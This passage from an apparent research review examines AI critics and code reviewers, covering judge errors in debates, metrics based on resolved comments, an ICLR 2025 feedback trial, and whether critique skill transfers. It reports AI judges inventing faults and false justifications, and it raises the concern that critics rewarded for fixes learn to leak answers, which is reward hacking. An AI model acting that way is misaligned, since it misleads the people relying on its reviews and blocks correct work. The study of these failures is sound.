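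A reviser might still have produced a working program, as with most of the mistaken complaints in Farrag's study, but a judge who believed the trace would reject a correct answer.

Judges also invented faults and excuses. One judge rejected a correct program that both the proposer and the critic had approved, claiming that it would overwrite the last item in a list. The line just above the one the judge cited prevents this. In another debate, a critic correctly warned that a program failed on input 0, though it misstated what the program would print. The judge wrongly claimed that the code had a special case for 0 and approved the program with 99% confidence.

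The scores in this study measure only verdicts, not the critics' reasons. The figures on how often judges did their own checking come from a Claude Opus model's labels of the transcripts, which no person tested. The study is therefore good evidence about what judges need, but much weaker evidence on whether an investigator could rely on the critics' explanations.

### Comments that people act on

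When no test exists, developers often measure a critic by whether people act on its comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) studied comments that AI reviewers left on public Python projects. It counted a comment as useful if a person marked the discussion as resolved or replied that the problem had been dealt with. By this measure, 37,512 of 53,086 comments (71%) were useful.

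A resolved comment is weaker evidence than a passing fix, which at least shows that the new program works on the tests. Resolution shows only that someone closed the discussion, perhaps because they agreed, the change was easy, or they wanted to move on. The strongest predictor of resolution was a code suggestion within the comment. Reviewers may offer code more often when the fault is clear, but suggested code also makes it easier to act on the comment without checking the diagnosis.

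People do reject some bad comments. In 470 discussions of unresolved comments, the most common themes were incorrect suggestions and deliberate design choices. But only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had any reply, so developers usually gave no reason for leaving a comment unresolved. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that developers, particularly less experienced ones, were more likely to address concise and specific comments. The less experienced developers may have had more to learn from the comments or been less able to recognise the wrong ones.

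Different measures of agreement can also make a reviewer look much better or worse. Trębacz and colleagues report that programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, engineers marked less than 1% of its reviewer's findings as incorrect. These are different products, but a single reviewer could have both figures, because people can ignore a comment without marking it wrong.

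Even a change to the right lines may not fix the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. One edit only reformats the line. The next rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero, a third fixes the problem, and a fourth changes another function and lets zero through again. A rule that treats the complaint as resolved once the line it refers to has changed would be right about only one of these four versions.

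Alenezi tested such a rule on 441 complaints in artificial program histories. The rule marked the fault as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still present. Rerunning tests written from the comments each time the relevant code changed reduced this to 13%. The histories were built to include such failures, so the figures don't show how often these failures happen in real projects.

### AI feedback to conference reviewers

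A randomised trial can show whether feedback made people act, but not whether the feedback was right. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at ICLR 2025, a large AI conference. An AI system gave reviewers feedback on their criticisms of submitted papers, so it was in effect critiquing critiques. It looked for vague comments, questions that the submitted paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The team randomly selected about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, which reviewers could ignore.

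Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so roughly a third of the updates would probably have happened anyway. The comparison is inexact because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but were already good enough not to need any.

A language model estimated that reviewers had incorporated 12,222 of the 69,836 pieces of feedback, or about 18%. Most of the feedback was a request to be more specific. In one case, a reviewer complained that a paper tested its method only on classifying images. The system suggested asking how the method might work for detecting objects or dividing an image into parts, and the reviewer copied the suggested questions almost word for word. This counts as a success even though the reviewer's complaint about the paper did not change.

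Two AI researchers compared old and new versions of 100 updated reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the new version 89% of the time. The team chose these from reviews that incorporated more than 60% of their feedback, so the figure doesn't describe all updates. Clearer reviews help authors, but nobody checked whether the criticisms were true, and a reviewer can make a false criticism more specific. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly, at 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the others.

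### Whether skill at diagnosis carries over

The case for training critics on checkable work is that some of the skill should be general. Noticing that a conclusion doesn't follow from a premise is useful in a proof, a program or a policy report. RefCritic's critics became better at finding the first wrong step without training on labelled steps, and CriticGPT, trained only on code, found problems in answers that did not involve code.

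Newer results also show some transfer. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewarded a model for correctly judging programs as well as for writing them. On four kinds of logic problem, the model scored 4.0 points higher on average than one trained only to write programs. *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026) used a trained critic as the only source of reward for another model, and found that the critic's judgements still provided a useful signal, most clearly on a graph generation task. But researchers could check the work in both papers, because logic problems have answer keys and the critic in *Verify Less, Evolve More* replaced an empirical test that they could still have run. The *Critique-Coder* result also measures solving logic problems rather than explaining other people's errors.

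The opposing view is that rewarding a critic for successful fixes teaches it whatever helps the reviser succeed, such as leaking the answer. That works well on a mathematics problem, but a research plan has no single correct answer to leak. A critic that had relied on leaking answers would have to start diagnosing faults, which its training never required. Xi and colleagues found that rewards for fixes alone did not reliably teach critics to tell right answers from wrong ones, which supports this worry.

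Two studies of open-ended tasks give it some further support. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that models trained on open-ended requests with a reward model, which scores answers without an answer key, also improved at mathematics and code. Training with a verifier gave only limited gains on open-ended tasks, regardless of which requests the models trained on. These models wrote answers rather than critiques, however, and critics may behave differently. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* trained critics for creative writing and long research reports. Critics rewarded only for the quality of the revision did worse than those whose reward also depended on whether the writer used the feedback and improved the aspect it addressed.

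On this evidence, a critic's skill at giving verdicts probably carries over to similar checkable tasks, but it is much less certain that its ability to make true diagnoses carries over to open-ended work. The most encouraging result for open-ended work comes from CriticGPT, which learned from bugs that people had planted and described rather than from fixes that worked.

Researchers could test this more directly by planting known flaws in open-ended work. For example, they could alter a plan for a drug trial so that the patients who get the drug are younger than those who don't. They could then compare a critic before and after training on program fixes, counting how often each version names the age difference and how many other faults it invents.
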